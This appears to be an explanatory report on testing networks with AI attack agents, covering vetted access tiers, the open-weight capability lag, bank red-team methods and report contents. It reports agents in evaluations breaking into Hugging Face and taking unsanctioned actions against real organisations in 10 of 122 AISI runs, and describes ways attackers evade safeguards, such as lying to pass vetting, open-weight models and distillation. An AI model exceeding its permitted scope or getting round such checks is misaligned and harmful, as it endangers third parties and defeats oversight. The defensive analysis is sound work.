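| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised penetration tests, red teaming, writing exploits, and models specialised for cyber work |

Even at its highest tier, Anthropic prohibits some of what a criminal might do, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. The US government helps review every application for that tier.

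Neither of the lower tiers covers penetration testing, so the medical device manufacturer would need Red Team Access for its weekend test. To get it, the manufacturer would need a named in-house testing team with evidence of its skill, background checks, and tight controls on accounts and devices. If it relies on outside testers, the testing firm has to apply and get a second approval to work for customers. Anthropic's rules for such services let the customer see only finished reports, not the model's raw output, so the manufacturer would have to trust the firm to disclose how often the model refused to continue.

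According to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, the company may turn down an applicant if it can't confirm who they are or if their main business isn't defence. It also considers whether a government could compel the organisation to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Refused applicants keep access to the public models and any lower tier they qualified for, and they can reapply after seven days. OpenAI warns that buying its products doesn't guarantee approval. Neither company's programme page gives the number of refusals, so outsiders can't tell how many legitimate defenders have been refused.

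### When is a clean test reassuring?

When a test attack fails, the result applies only to attackers who have no resources the tester lacked. Controlled access affects one of those resources, the model. The defender's model can be stronger than the attacker's, equally strong, weaker, or the same model restricted by safeguards.

Suppose the manufacturer was a Glasswing member in June 2026 and tested its network with Mythos 5, while a criminal group had only GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for cyber work that AISI had then tested. If the test found no way in, that would be evidence that the group couldn't find one either, as long as the manufacturer's harness, budget and information were at least as good as the group's. The evidence wouldn't be conclusive, because a weaker model can find flaws that a stronger one misses, as GLM-5.3 did in Echo's comparison. The result would also go out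 of date once the group got a better model.

If the manufacturer and the attacker have the same model, a test that finds no weaknesses is moderately reassuring, but the attacker may have other advantages, such as a leaked password or the patience for 50 attempts. Open-weight models make this kind of test easy to set up, since the manufacturer can download the model it expects criminals to use and run it without anyone's permission. The records of the manufacturer's weaknesses then stay on its own computers.

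When a weaker model fails to break into a network, that is almost no evidence about what a better-equipped attacker could do. Even a company with privileged access can be misled this way. When AISI later ran Mythos 5 on Zero Energy, the model failed in all 12 attempts, although both Astra models could take over that network.

The last possibility is the easiest to overlook: the defender seems to have the same model as the attacker, but safeguards limit what the defender can do with it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Safeguards on AI models then reportedly hindered the people investigating the break-in. Investigators have to examine malicious code and reconstruct what an attacker did, and filters can misclassify this work as planning an attack. Anthropic warns that its filters may interrupt malware analysis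 and exploit checking for anyone outside its verification programme. An intruder can avoid such filters by using an open-weight model.

The same imbalance can make a penetration test underestimate what an attacker can do. Suppose an attack takes ten requests, a filter blocks each one 20% of the time, and one block ends the run. An agent that would otherwise always succeed would then finish only 11% of its runs (0.8^10). A test in which no attack succeeds under these conditions gives little reassurance about an attacker with an unrestricted copy of the model.

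A company could easily run a penetration test with the model's safeguards still on without realising it. GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for Daybreak Blue customers. Only Red customers can reduce its refusals, and they must switch Daybreak on because OpenAI leaves it off by default. If a company tests with Fable 5, Opus 4.8 may answer some of the most important requests instead. Unless the company checks which model answered, it may attribute a failure to Fable 5 that was partly due to Opus 4.8.

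### How far do open-weight models trail?

Controlled access can't keep an ability from criminals once an open-weight model, which anyone can download, has it. AISI therefore measures how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. It counts the months between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that matches its results. Through most of 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. In July 2026, AISI estimated it at 4 to 7 months.

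The July estimate came from a set of 70 short tasks and from The Last Ones. The short tasks ranged from ones that a technical person without cyber training could do to ones that need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per short task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and ten runs on The Last Ones. The table also includes AISI's later test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

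| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None (below Claude Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three newer ranges | Claude Mythos 5 | About 4.5 months |

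AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it had few ranges and couldn't tell whether a model stalled from a lack of hacking skill or from losing track of a long task. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be shorter.

Open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28. An attacker who can retry could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus.

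In July, AISI said its results couldn't predict whether open-weight models would soon match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. Early evidence suggested they might not. NIST reports a test of writing exploits that let an attacker run any code on the target, in which Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, succeeded on none of 41 samples. The most cyber-capable models succeeded on an average of 20.

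On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi, an open-weight model, had reached the level of Mythos 5, June's best closed model, on AISI's ranges. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) reports that both models used the same harness, with a budget of 200 million tokens per attempt. AISI turned off Mythos 5's safeguards and ran Kimi as Moonshot released it.

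The first range, Doing Life, simulates a small company with basic protections, including antivirus software on every machine. The attack takes 23 steps and starts inside the network. Kimi finished it in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. In a harder version, the model starts outside with no passwords and must break in through a vulnerable website. Kimi finished once in ten attempts, while Mythos 5 got no further than step 21. Neither model succeeded in 12 attempts at Zero Energy.

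With so few runs, "comparable" is imprecise. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65%, and two in ten with 3% to 56%. AISI accepts that it can't rule out modest differences. It also notes that nobody defended the networks, setting off alarms had no consequences, and both Doing Life ranges contained a planted route. AISI didn't test how well Kimi writes exploits, which is where Kimi K3 had been weakest, so the lag in that skill could be longer than 4.5 months.

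Kimi refused none of the tasks, so AISI had no safeguards to remove. Each successful run cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, the total spent per success would be about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the harder version.

### Turning the lag into a planning figure

A defender with early access can use the lag to estimate how long it has to prepare. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). By 4 November, anyone could download the weights of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro from Hugging Face (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*). A Glasswing member that received Mythos 5 on the first day and kept its access therefore had 148 days, or about five months, to find and fix what the model could exploit. AISI's figure of 4.5 months is slightly shorter because Moonshot offered Kimi as an online service before publishing the weights.

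Most companies had far less time. Suppose the manufacturer applied for Red Team Access on 6 October, the day Anthropic announced the new tiers, and was approved within the two-week target. It could have started testing with a Mythos-class model on 20 October, 15 days before the Kimi weights were available. If it used Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic would have needed about five more working days to switch on Mythos, leaving about eight days for testing. Since June, the manufacturer could have used Fable 5 to search its own source code, which Anthropic allows on its public models, but not to run a full penetration test.

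The window also has to cover repairs, which often take longer than the search. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing, it wrote that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. Suppose the manufacturer gets access on the first day, spends two weeks testing and finds 200 flaws, and its engineers can repair ten a week. If the window lasts 21 weeks, they have 19 weeks for repairs and leave ten flaws open. If the lag is four months, or about 17 weeks, they have 15 weeks for repairs and leave 50 open. The manufacturer should therefore plan for the shorter lag and repair the most dangerous flaws first.

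OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, one of today's best models, in mid-November 2026. If open-weight models trail it by four to seven months, one with similar ability will appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027. Martin reports that the NCSC also expects open-weight models to match today's closed frontier models during 2027. Criminals would then have a model that can take over a network like Zero Energy's, at least when nobody is watching the network.

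Not every criminal will be able to run such a model privately. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of about 35 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. But an attacker can rent chips or use a company that hosts the model.

### What could shorten the window?

The five-month figure assumes that attackers wait for an open-weight model. Some won't have to, and tuning can shorten the wait for the rest. If tuning let an open-weight model handle tasks that are 50% longer, the gain would equal about 2.7 months of progress at AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, and a five-month window would shrink to a little over two months.

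A thief with a copy of Mythos 5's weights could run it without filters or monitoring, and everyone else would immediately lose the time that restricted access gives them to prepare. There seems to be no public case of anyone stealing the weights of a model this strong. But in 2023, Meta gave approved researchers copies of its LLaMA model, and somebody posted the weights online within about a week. Anthropic and OpenAI run their restricted models on their own or cloud providers' servers, so an approved user has no copy to leak.

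An approved user can still lose a password or key. Feedbagel's *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research* lists a news report that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos. One headline is weak evidence, but the risk grows with the number of organisations that have access. If each of 200 organisations has a 1% chance of losing control of an account during the window, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. Anthropic requires customers with Defense Access to replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will no longer accept long-lived keys from them. ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen AI key for about three weeks, so a seven-day limit would have shortened their access considerably.

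**Copying through outputs.** In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's answers. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 did well on ordinary benchmarks and badly on exploits. Claude's filters block advanced offensive requests, so its public answers would contain few examples of those skills. If this is right, safeguards lengthen the lag as well as stopping direct misuse. But the protection didn't last long for network attacks. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges within months. An approved account would also be a much better source for distillation, since it gives answers that the public version refuses.

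Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so an attacker who fully bypassed Fable's safeguards on 9 June would have had roughly what Glasswing members had, with no delay. An attacker could also try to pass the vetting by lying, much as GTG-1002 told Claude that its operators worked for security firms. OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that its identity and use checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

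A state that develops its own AI doesn't need to wait for Moonshot to release a model. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find zero-days for weeks before announcing it, and some partners had also been using it for several weeks. A state laboratory could do the same with its own model and never announce it, so the manufacturer can't rely on the lag between public models for warning of such an attacker.

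The window is therefore a reasonable estimate of when ordinary criminals will have an ability, but only an upper limit on how long a capable state will take to get it. Stolen accounts and bypassed safeguards can also give individual attackers early access, though the developer can then ban the account or improve the filter.

### Should defenders get access first?

The case for giving defenders early access is strongest for software that many people use. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Once the maintainers fixed the flaw, every user who installed the fix was safer, including those who didn't know about Glasswing. If attackers will get a similar model within months, it makes sense to use that time for repairs.

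The argument is weaker for the manufacturer's own network. Apple and Microsoft can fix the software the manufacturer buys, but they can't find a forgotten server or an account with too many permissions on its network. To find those, the manufacturer needs access to the AI or a testing firm that has it.

Many defenders don't have access to frontier AI, and AI companies now help decide who does. Axios calls this a new centre of power in cybersecurity. About 200 organisations had Mythos Preview by June, while Anthropic wrote of "millions of organizations and developers who are vulnerable". Export controls also excluded foreign defenders for a time, regardless of how much they needed the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes how the company has since put Mythos 5 into existing defensive products. This should help hospitals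 and utilities that have no red team.

The repairs can make things worse for organisations that are slow to install them. Attackers learn from patches, and Axios reports that Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. When early users find thousands of flaws, everyone else has many patches to install before attackers study them. CyberScoop cites a joint report by three security organisations, which concluded that companies are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to exploit flaws faster than companies can patch them. This is a reason to help slow organisations patch, because flaws left in place would remain available to attackers.

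Some critics doubt that the danger was as great as Anthropic claimed. When a developer withholds a model, most people can't check the developer's claims about it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares Mythos Preview's launch with that of GPT-2 in 2019, which OpenAI promoted while withholding it as too dangerous. The research group Epoch AI reports another sceptical argument, that no catastrophe followed the launch of GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

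That argument isn't very strong, because GPT-5.5 had safeguards and attackers usually take time to adopt new methods. Outsiders can also check some of Anthropic's claims. AISI's independent tests supported the claim that Mythos Preview was a large advance. Anthropic also published cryptographic hashes for flaws that still needed a fix. These are short codes computed from a secret text. Once Anthropic reveals the text, anyone can recompute the code to confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed the text. The hashes don't show how serious the flaws are or how many Anthropic missed.

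The AISI results support a different complaint, that the head start was short. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that within a month of the Mythos announcement, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten runs, one fewer than Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* reports that in June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Five months later, Moonshot published a model that matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges.

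Early access can also make defenders overconfident. A board that hears "we tested with the strongest model available" may assume that no attacker could do better, although a state might have a stronger model and a criminal might have an employee's password. The board may also rely on the result for too long. If the manufacturer had passed a test with Mythos 5 in July 2026, a four-month lag from the model's release would have meant assuming from early October that criminals could use an equally strong model.

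## How can a test allow for attackers who hold more than the tester?

Banks faced this problem before AI agents existed. A bank's red team has a few months and must obey the law, while a state-backed group can study the same bank for a year and bribe its staff. Financial regulators therefore designed tests in which the bank gives its red team some of what a better-equipped attacker would already have. Companies can use the same method with AI agents, and they can also measure how much each advantage helps the attacker.

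### How banks test themselves

UK regulators have run a scheme called CBEST since 2014. Its European counterpart is TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), and the European Central Bank (ECB) lists 20 countries that have adopted it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes such tests compulsory for important financial firms. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025), significant banks must test at least every three years.

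The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), cover the most important banks, payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, and the largest stock exchanges and insurers. Authorities can exempt a firm if its risks don't justify a test. The medical device manufacturer isn't covered, but organisations of any type or size can follow the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) voluntarily.

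Only a small control team inside the bank knows about the test, because the blue team would be more alert than usual if it expected an attack. An outside intelligence company studies which groups might attack the bank and what they could learn about it, including any leaked passwords, and uses this to write attack scenarios. The control team picks at least three. The red team then attacks the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks and tries to reach "flags", agreed objectives in the systems behind critical services. One scenario may use methods that no known group has used yet (the ECB calls this "scenario-X").

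### Leg-ups and assumed breach

When a red team gets stuck or runs out of time, the control team can give it a *leg-up*, which the European Commission defines as help or information that lets testers continue an attack when they can't advance on their own. A leg-up may be information, such as a description of the target system, or access, such as a working account. The Bank of England's CBEST guide also calls this "de-chaining", because it lets the testers skip a link in the chain of attack.

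The ECB allows a bank to give its testers only information that an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and no legal or ethical limits. The bank shouldn't hand over the flags or switch off its security controls. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) guidance on test plans, testers list in advance the leg-ups, or help from the bank, that they may need, with a deadline for each. They must also record the ones they use, so that nobody later mistakes that help for access the testers gained themselves.

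Suppose the manufacturer hires a human red team, which spends five weeks sending fraudulent emails to employees without success. At the deadline, the control team gives the red team a leg-up by opening one of the emails on an ordinary office laptop. Three weeks later, the red team reaches the customer database. The board learns that the staff resisted the emails for five weeks. Because of the leg-up, it also learns that a single mistake would have exposed the database.

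A leg-up can also make an attack look easier than it is, because a red team that is given a foothold doesn't risk being noticed while trying to get one. A real intruder who spent five weeks sending emails might have alerted the security staff, who would then have been watching when one of the emails worked.

An *assumed breach* test starts from inside the network. CBEST includes these tests in the form of malicious-insider and supply-chain scenarios, in which the attacker is an employee or gets in through a supplier. The bank and the testers agree in advance which account the attacker has, what it permits, and what the attacker knows about the business. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* recommends these scenarios because they test controls inside the network, "where defences may be less concentrated" than at the perimeter. AISI's search of its own cloud platform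 was also an assumed breach test.

If the intelligence company finds a serious flaw before the attack begins, CBEST also lets the bank repair it at once and the testers then simulate it, so that the repair doesn't put them at a disadvantage. At the end, the testers say what else they think they could have achieved with more time and resources. Their opinion is useful but still a guess, which a company using AI agents can check by running the test again with more resources.

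### Varying one advantage at a time

An AI agent can start each run afresh, whereas a human red team can't forget a network diagram once it has seen one, so any help it gets affects the rest of the test. A company can run the same agent 40 times without a password and 40 times with one, and then attribute most of the difference in results to the password. The company has to restore the network to the same state before each run, which is much easier on a copy than on the live network.

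The company first has to decide which advantages to vary. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest estimating how much time, effort and knowledge each stage of an attack takes a human attacker, and how hard the stage is to repeat against many targets. An advantage that removes a demanding stage deserves its own test, ahead of any that speeds up an easy one.

Suppose the manufacturer picks five advantages: an employee's password, the source code of its customer website, a specialised attack harness, ten times the token budget, and a stronger model. A baseline agent with none of them reaches the customer database in 2 of 40 runs (5%), and an agent with all five reaches it in 34 of 40 (85%). The manufacturer then adds each advantage separately to the baseline agent, and removes each one separately from the fully equipped agent. The figures in this example are invented.

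| Advantage | Successes in 40 runs when the baseline agent gains it | Successes in 40 runs when the fully equipped agent loses it | Control that would remove or weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's password | 18 (45%) | 12 (30%) | A second proof of identity at login |
| Source code | 6 (15%) | 32 (80%) | Finding and repairing the flaws first |
| Specialised harness | 5 (13%) | 31 (78%) | None directly |
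| Ten times the token budget | 4 (10%) | 30 (75%) | Noticing and removing intruders sooner |
| Stronger model | 10 (25%) | 22 (55%) | None directly |

The password matters most in both columns. Adding it raises the baseline agent's success rate from 5% to 45%, and removing it lowers the fully equipped agent's rate from 85% to 30%. The stronger model has the second-largest effect. The other three differences are too small to rank. For example, if the true success rate was 10% with or without the source code, a gap of four or more successes would still appear about one time in five.

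The first column shows what a weak attacker would gain from an advantage. The second shows how much a control could achieve against an attacker who has every other advantage, which is usually what a company wants to know before it spends money. To check the control, the manufacturer should introduce the second proof of identity and repeat the password test. If successes fall from 18 to about 2, the control has removed the advantage. The manufacturer should also test an agent that starts in the session of an employee who has already logged in, because a second proof at login wouldn't stop that attacker.

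The advantage with the largest effect isn't always the largest source of risk, because attackers may be unlikely to have it. Suppose there's a 30% chance that an attacker has a working password and a 90% chance that they will have the stronger model within a year. For an attacker who otherwise resembles the baseline agent, the password adds an average of 12 percentage points to the risk (0.3 × 40), and the model adds 18 (0.9 × 20). The manufacturer can't take the model away from attackers, but it can test which of its controls still work against an agent that has it.

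This plan needs 12 set-ups, or 480 runs. At $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, the runs would cost about $81,000, plus the extra cost of the larger token budget. Testing all 32 possible combinations would take 1,280 runs and about $215,000. The cheaper plan can miss two advantages that help only when an attacker has both. If adding an advantage does little for the baseline agent but removing it makes the fully equipped agent do much worse, the manufacturer should test that advantage paired with each of the others.

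### Defining adversaries by their resources

To decide which combination of advantages is realistic, a company needs to specify which attackers it expects to face. Labels such as "criminal" or "state" are too broad. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024) defines five levels of attacker by their resources. RAND developed the levels for attackers who want to steal the parameters of AI models, but other companies can use them too.

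| Level | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempt | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for an opportunity | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operation by a leading cyber power | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by one of the strongest cyber powers | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

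AI agents have made the number of people a poorer measure of what an attacker can do. Runs like those in which GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy cost $168 each, so an amateur with $1,000 could pay for five, and an attacker with a level 2 budget could pay for 59. An amateur who got hold of such a model without safeguards could therefore attempt work that used to need a skilled team. Money and existing access are still useful measures, but a company should translate each level into a model, a harness, a token budget and a list of what the attacker already knows.

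Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's resources to a ladder. A state already has most of the rungs, such as staff, money and access, while a novice has few, and AI adds some of the missing ones. The same model can therefore make little difference to one attacker and a decisive difference to another, so an evaluation should state which resources it assumes the attacker already has.

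The manufacturer might describe a ransomware group as having the best open-weight model, a public attack harness, one stolen employee password and $10,000 of computing to spend on each victim. It might describe a state that wants the manufacturer's designs as also having a private model as capable as the best closed ones, the source code, and a zero-day in the manufacturer's remote-access device. A test can match the ransomware group's resources quite closely but can only approximate the state's, for instance by giving the testing agent a foothold behind the remote-access device in place of the zero-day.

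AI developers' own evaluations are of little help with the upper levels. The Frontier Model Forum reports that its members' safety frameworks focus on how much AI helps people with limited skills and on whether it can attack without human help. The frameworks generally don't set thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced groups, though the Forum concedes that these groups could also do great harm. When a developer reports that its model stays below a threshold for helping novices, the manufacturer learns almost nothing about what the model would add to a level 4 operation.

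### Choosing a safety margin

Even a good description of an attacker goes out of date, so a test should give the agent somewhat more than the company thinks the attacker has. Goemans and colleagues recommended such a margin without saying how large it should be. A company can base the margin on how fast AI is improving and how long it intends to rely on the result.

AISI estimates that the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, and later models have beaten that pace. At AISI's rate, the length grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/4.7) over *T* months, which is about 1.6 over three months, 2.4 over six months, 5.9 over a year and 200 over the three years that DORA allows between tests. No company can build a 200-fold margin into a test, so the only answer is to test more often.

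A company can't test with next year's model, but it may be able to use one that its attackers don't have yet. In July, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months between the best closed models and open-weight ones, so the best closed model gives a tester that much margin over criminals who rely on open-weight models. The margin shrinks from the day the model is released. If the manufacturer tests with GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-January 2027, two months after its release, two to five months of the margin remain. A retest in mid-April would be soon enough if the lag is five months or more, but if the lag is four, the criminals would have an equally capable model about a month before the retest.

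The manufacturer can also measure how fast AI is getting better at attacking its network. Suppose models that are a year old, six months old and new succeed in 5%, 15% and 35% of runs of the same test. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are 0.05, 0.18 and 0.54, so they roughly triple every six months. If that continues, the odds will be about 1.7 in another six months, a success rate of about 63%. The manufacturer should plan for that rate rather than for 35%.

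Progress can also be abrupt, as it was from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy. A tester who had recorded only whether each of Sol's runs succeeded would have seen nothing but failures, with no trend to extrapolate. Recording the furthest stage each model reached might have given some warning.

When attackers already have the same model as the tester, the tester's margin has to come from a larger budget and from leg-ups. In AISI's illustration, each doubling of the token budget adds 5.4 percentage points, so ten times the attacker's expected budget would add about 18 points. Any company can buy this margin, though a larger budget won't help if the model can't recognise the flaw. Banks could also use scenario-X to add margin, by having one of their three attacks carried out by an agent with a stronger model or a larger budget than any known group has.

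Since a successful attack with a generous margin reveals little about typical criminals, the manufacturer needs the results for weaker agents as well.

### Realism and containment

An agent that is as free to act as an attacker can do as much damage, and human red teams already accept limits for this reason. Under the European Commission's rules, they may not deliberately interrupt critical services or attack systems outside the agreed scope without permission. In CBEST, testers may reach a position from which they could launch a destructive attack, but they stop there.

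AISI used to give the agents on its ranges open internet access so that they could do what a capable human attacker can. It also had developers switch off their models' cyber filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026), agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test in late July. The institute found no resulting real-world harm. It no longer grants internet access by default, so testers must justify it. It is also adding finer network controls to its ranges, along with monitoring that can block an action as it happens. On 1 October, AISI published an update on these security changes and the remaining work.

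An agent without the internet can't download a tool that its testers forgot to install. It can't look up a newly published attack method, as the agents in Taiwan did when a route failed, or search public code for a company's leaked passwords. It also can't approach the target through a supplier or by deceiving an employee. These limits make the test underestimate a real attacker. But cutting off the internet also removes one cause of overestimation, because the agent can't look up the published solution to an exercise.

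Testers can make up for some of their disadvantage by giving the agent extra help. They can install a wide range of tools beforehand, provide an offline library of recent security research, and give the agent a password instead of letting it search for one. But the testers then decide what the agent can find, and an attacker on the open internet might discover something they didn't think to include.

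Leg-ups might also make agents safer to test. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. The institute thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards methods that break the rules. An agent that receives help after a fixed number of failed attempts would have less reason to look for such methods. Testers would still need containment, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

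Blocked runs also make the success rate uncertain. Suppose an agent makes 40 runs, of which 4 succeed, 30 fail, and 6 end when a monitor blocks an action outside the permitted scope. If the testers count the blocked runs as failures, the success rate is 10%. But if all six would have succeeded, a real attacker's rate would be 25%. The testers should report both figures and describe what each blocked run was targeting. If several were targeting the same supplier, the manufacturer has learned something about its own weaknesses without letting the agent attack that supplier.

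The company can then ask the supplier for permission to test that route. In finance, the European Commission's rules already let several firms that share an IT supplier run a pooled test, and at least one scenario must cover the supplier's systems.

### What a report should state

CSIS argues that safe tests can't perfectly reproduce real conditions, and shouldn't try to after the recent containment failures, so evaluators should disclose the limits of their results. Finance already has a model for this in the ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) guidance, which calls for summary reports to list the flags the red team captured and missed, the attacks the defenders detected, any help given to the red team ("leg-ups"), and any departures from the plan. A report on a test with AI agents should also describe the model, its safeguards and the number of runs, because each can change the result.

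| Item | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version and release date, and whether another model answered any requests |
| Safeguards | Whether they were on, reduced or off, and how many runs a refusal interrupted |
| Harness | Its name and tools, whether it had internet access, and any help from people |
| Budget | Tokens, time and money per run, and whether the agent was still making progress at the limit |
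| Number of runs | Every run, including those that failed, crashed or hit a block |
| Starting access | The accounts and information the agent had, and each later leg-up with its timing |
| Defenders present | Who was watching, whether they knew about the test, what they detected and whether they could respond |
| Known omissions | The systems, methods and types of attacker that the test left out |

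The manufacturer could tell its board, "Our AI tests failed to reach the customer database." That sentence contains none of the eight items. An invented report that contained them might read as follows:

"In January 2027, we ran GPT-6.2 Astra 40 times against a copy of our network, with reduced refusals and a standard coding agent. Refusals interrupted two runs. Each run had up to 100 million tokens and 24 hours, and nine were still making progress at the limit. The agent started outside the network with no password, no leg-ups and no internet access. It never reached the database. Our security staff, who didn't know about the test and could respond as usual, detected the agent in 31 runs. We didn't test stolen passwords, attacks through suppliers or deception of employees."

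A director who reads this can see that the nine unfinished runs need a larger budget and that the test left out stolen passwords. An outside expert could spot the same gaps without knowing any machine names, which matters because attackers can use a full test report as a guide. The Bank of England has firms remove server names, commands and staff details before they send a CBEST report to the regulator. A company can do the same and still publish all eight items.
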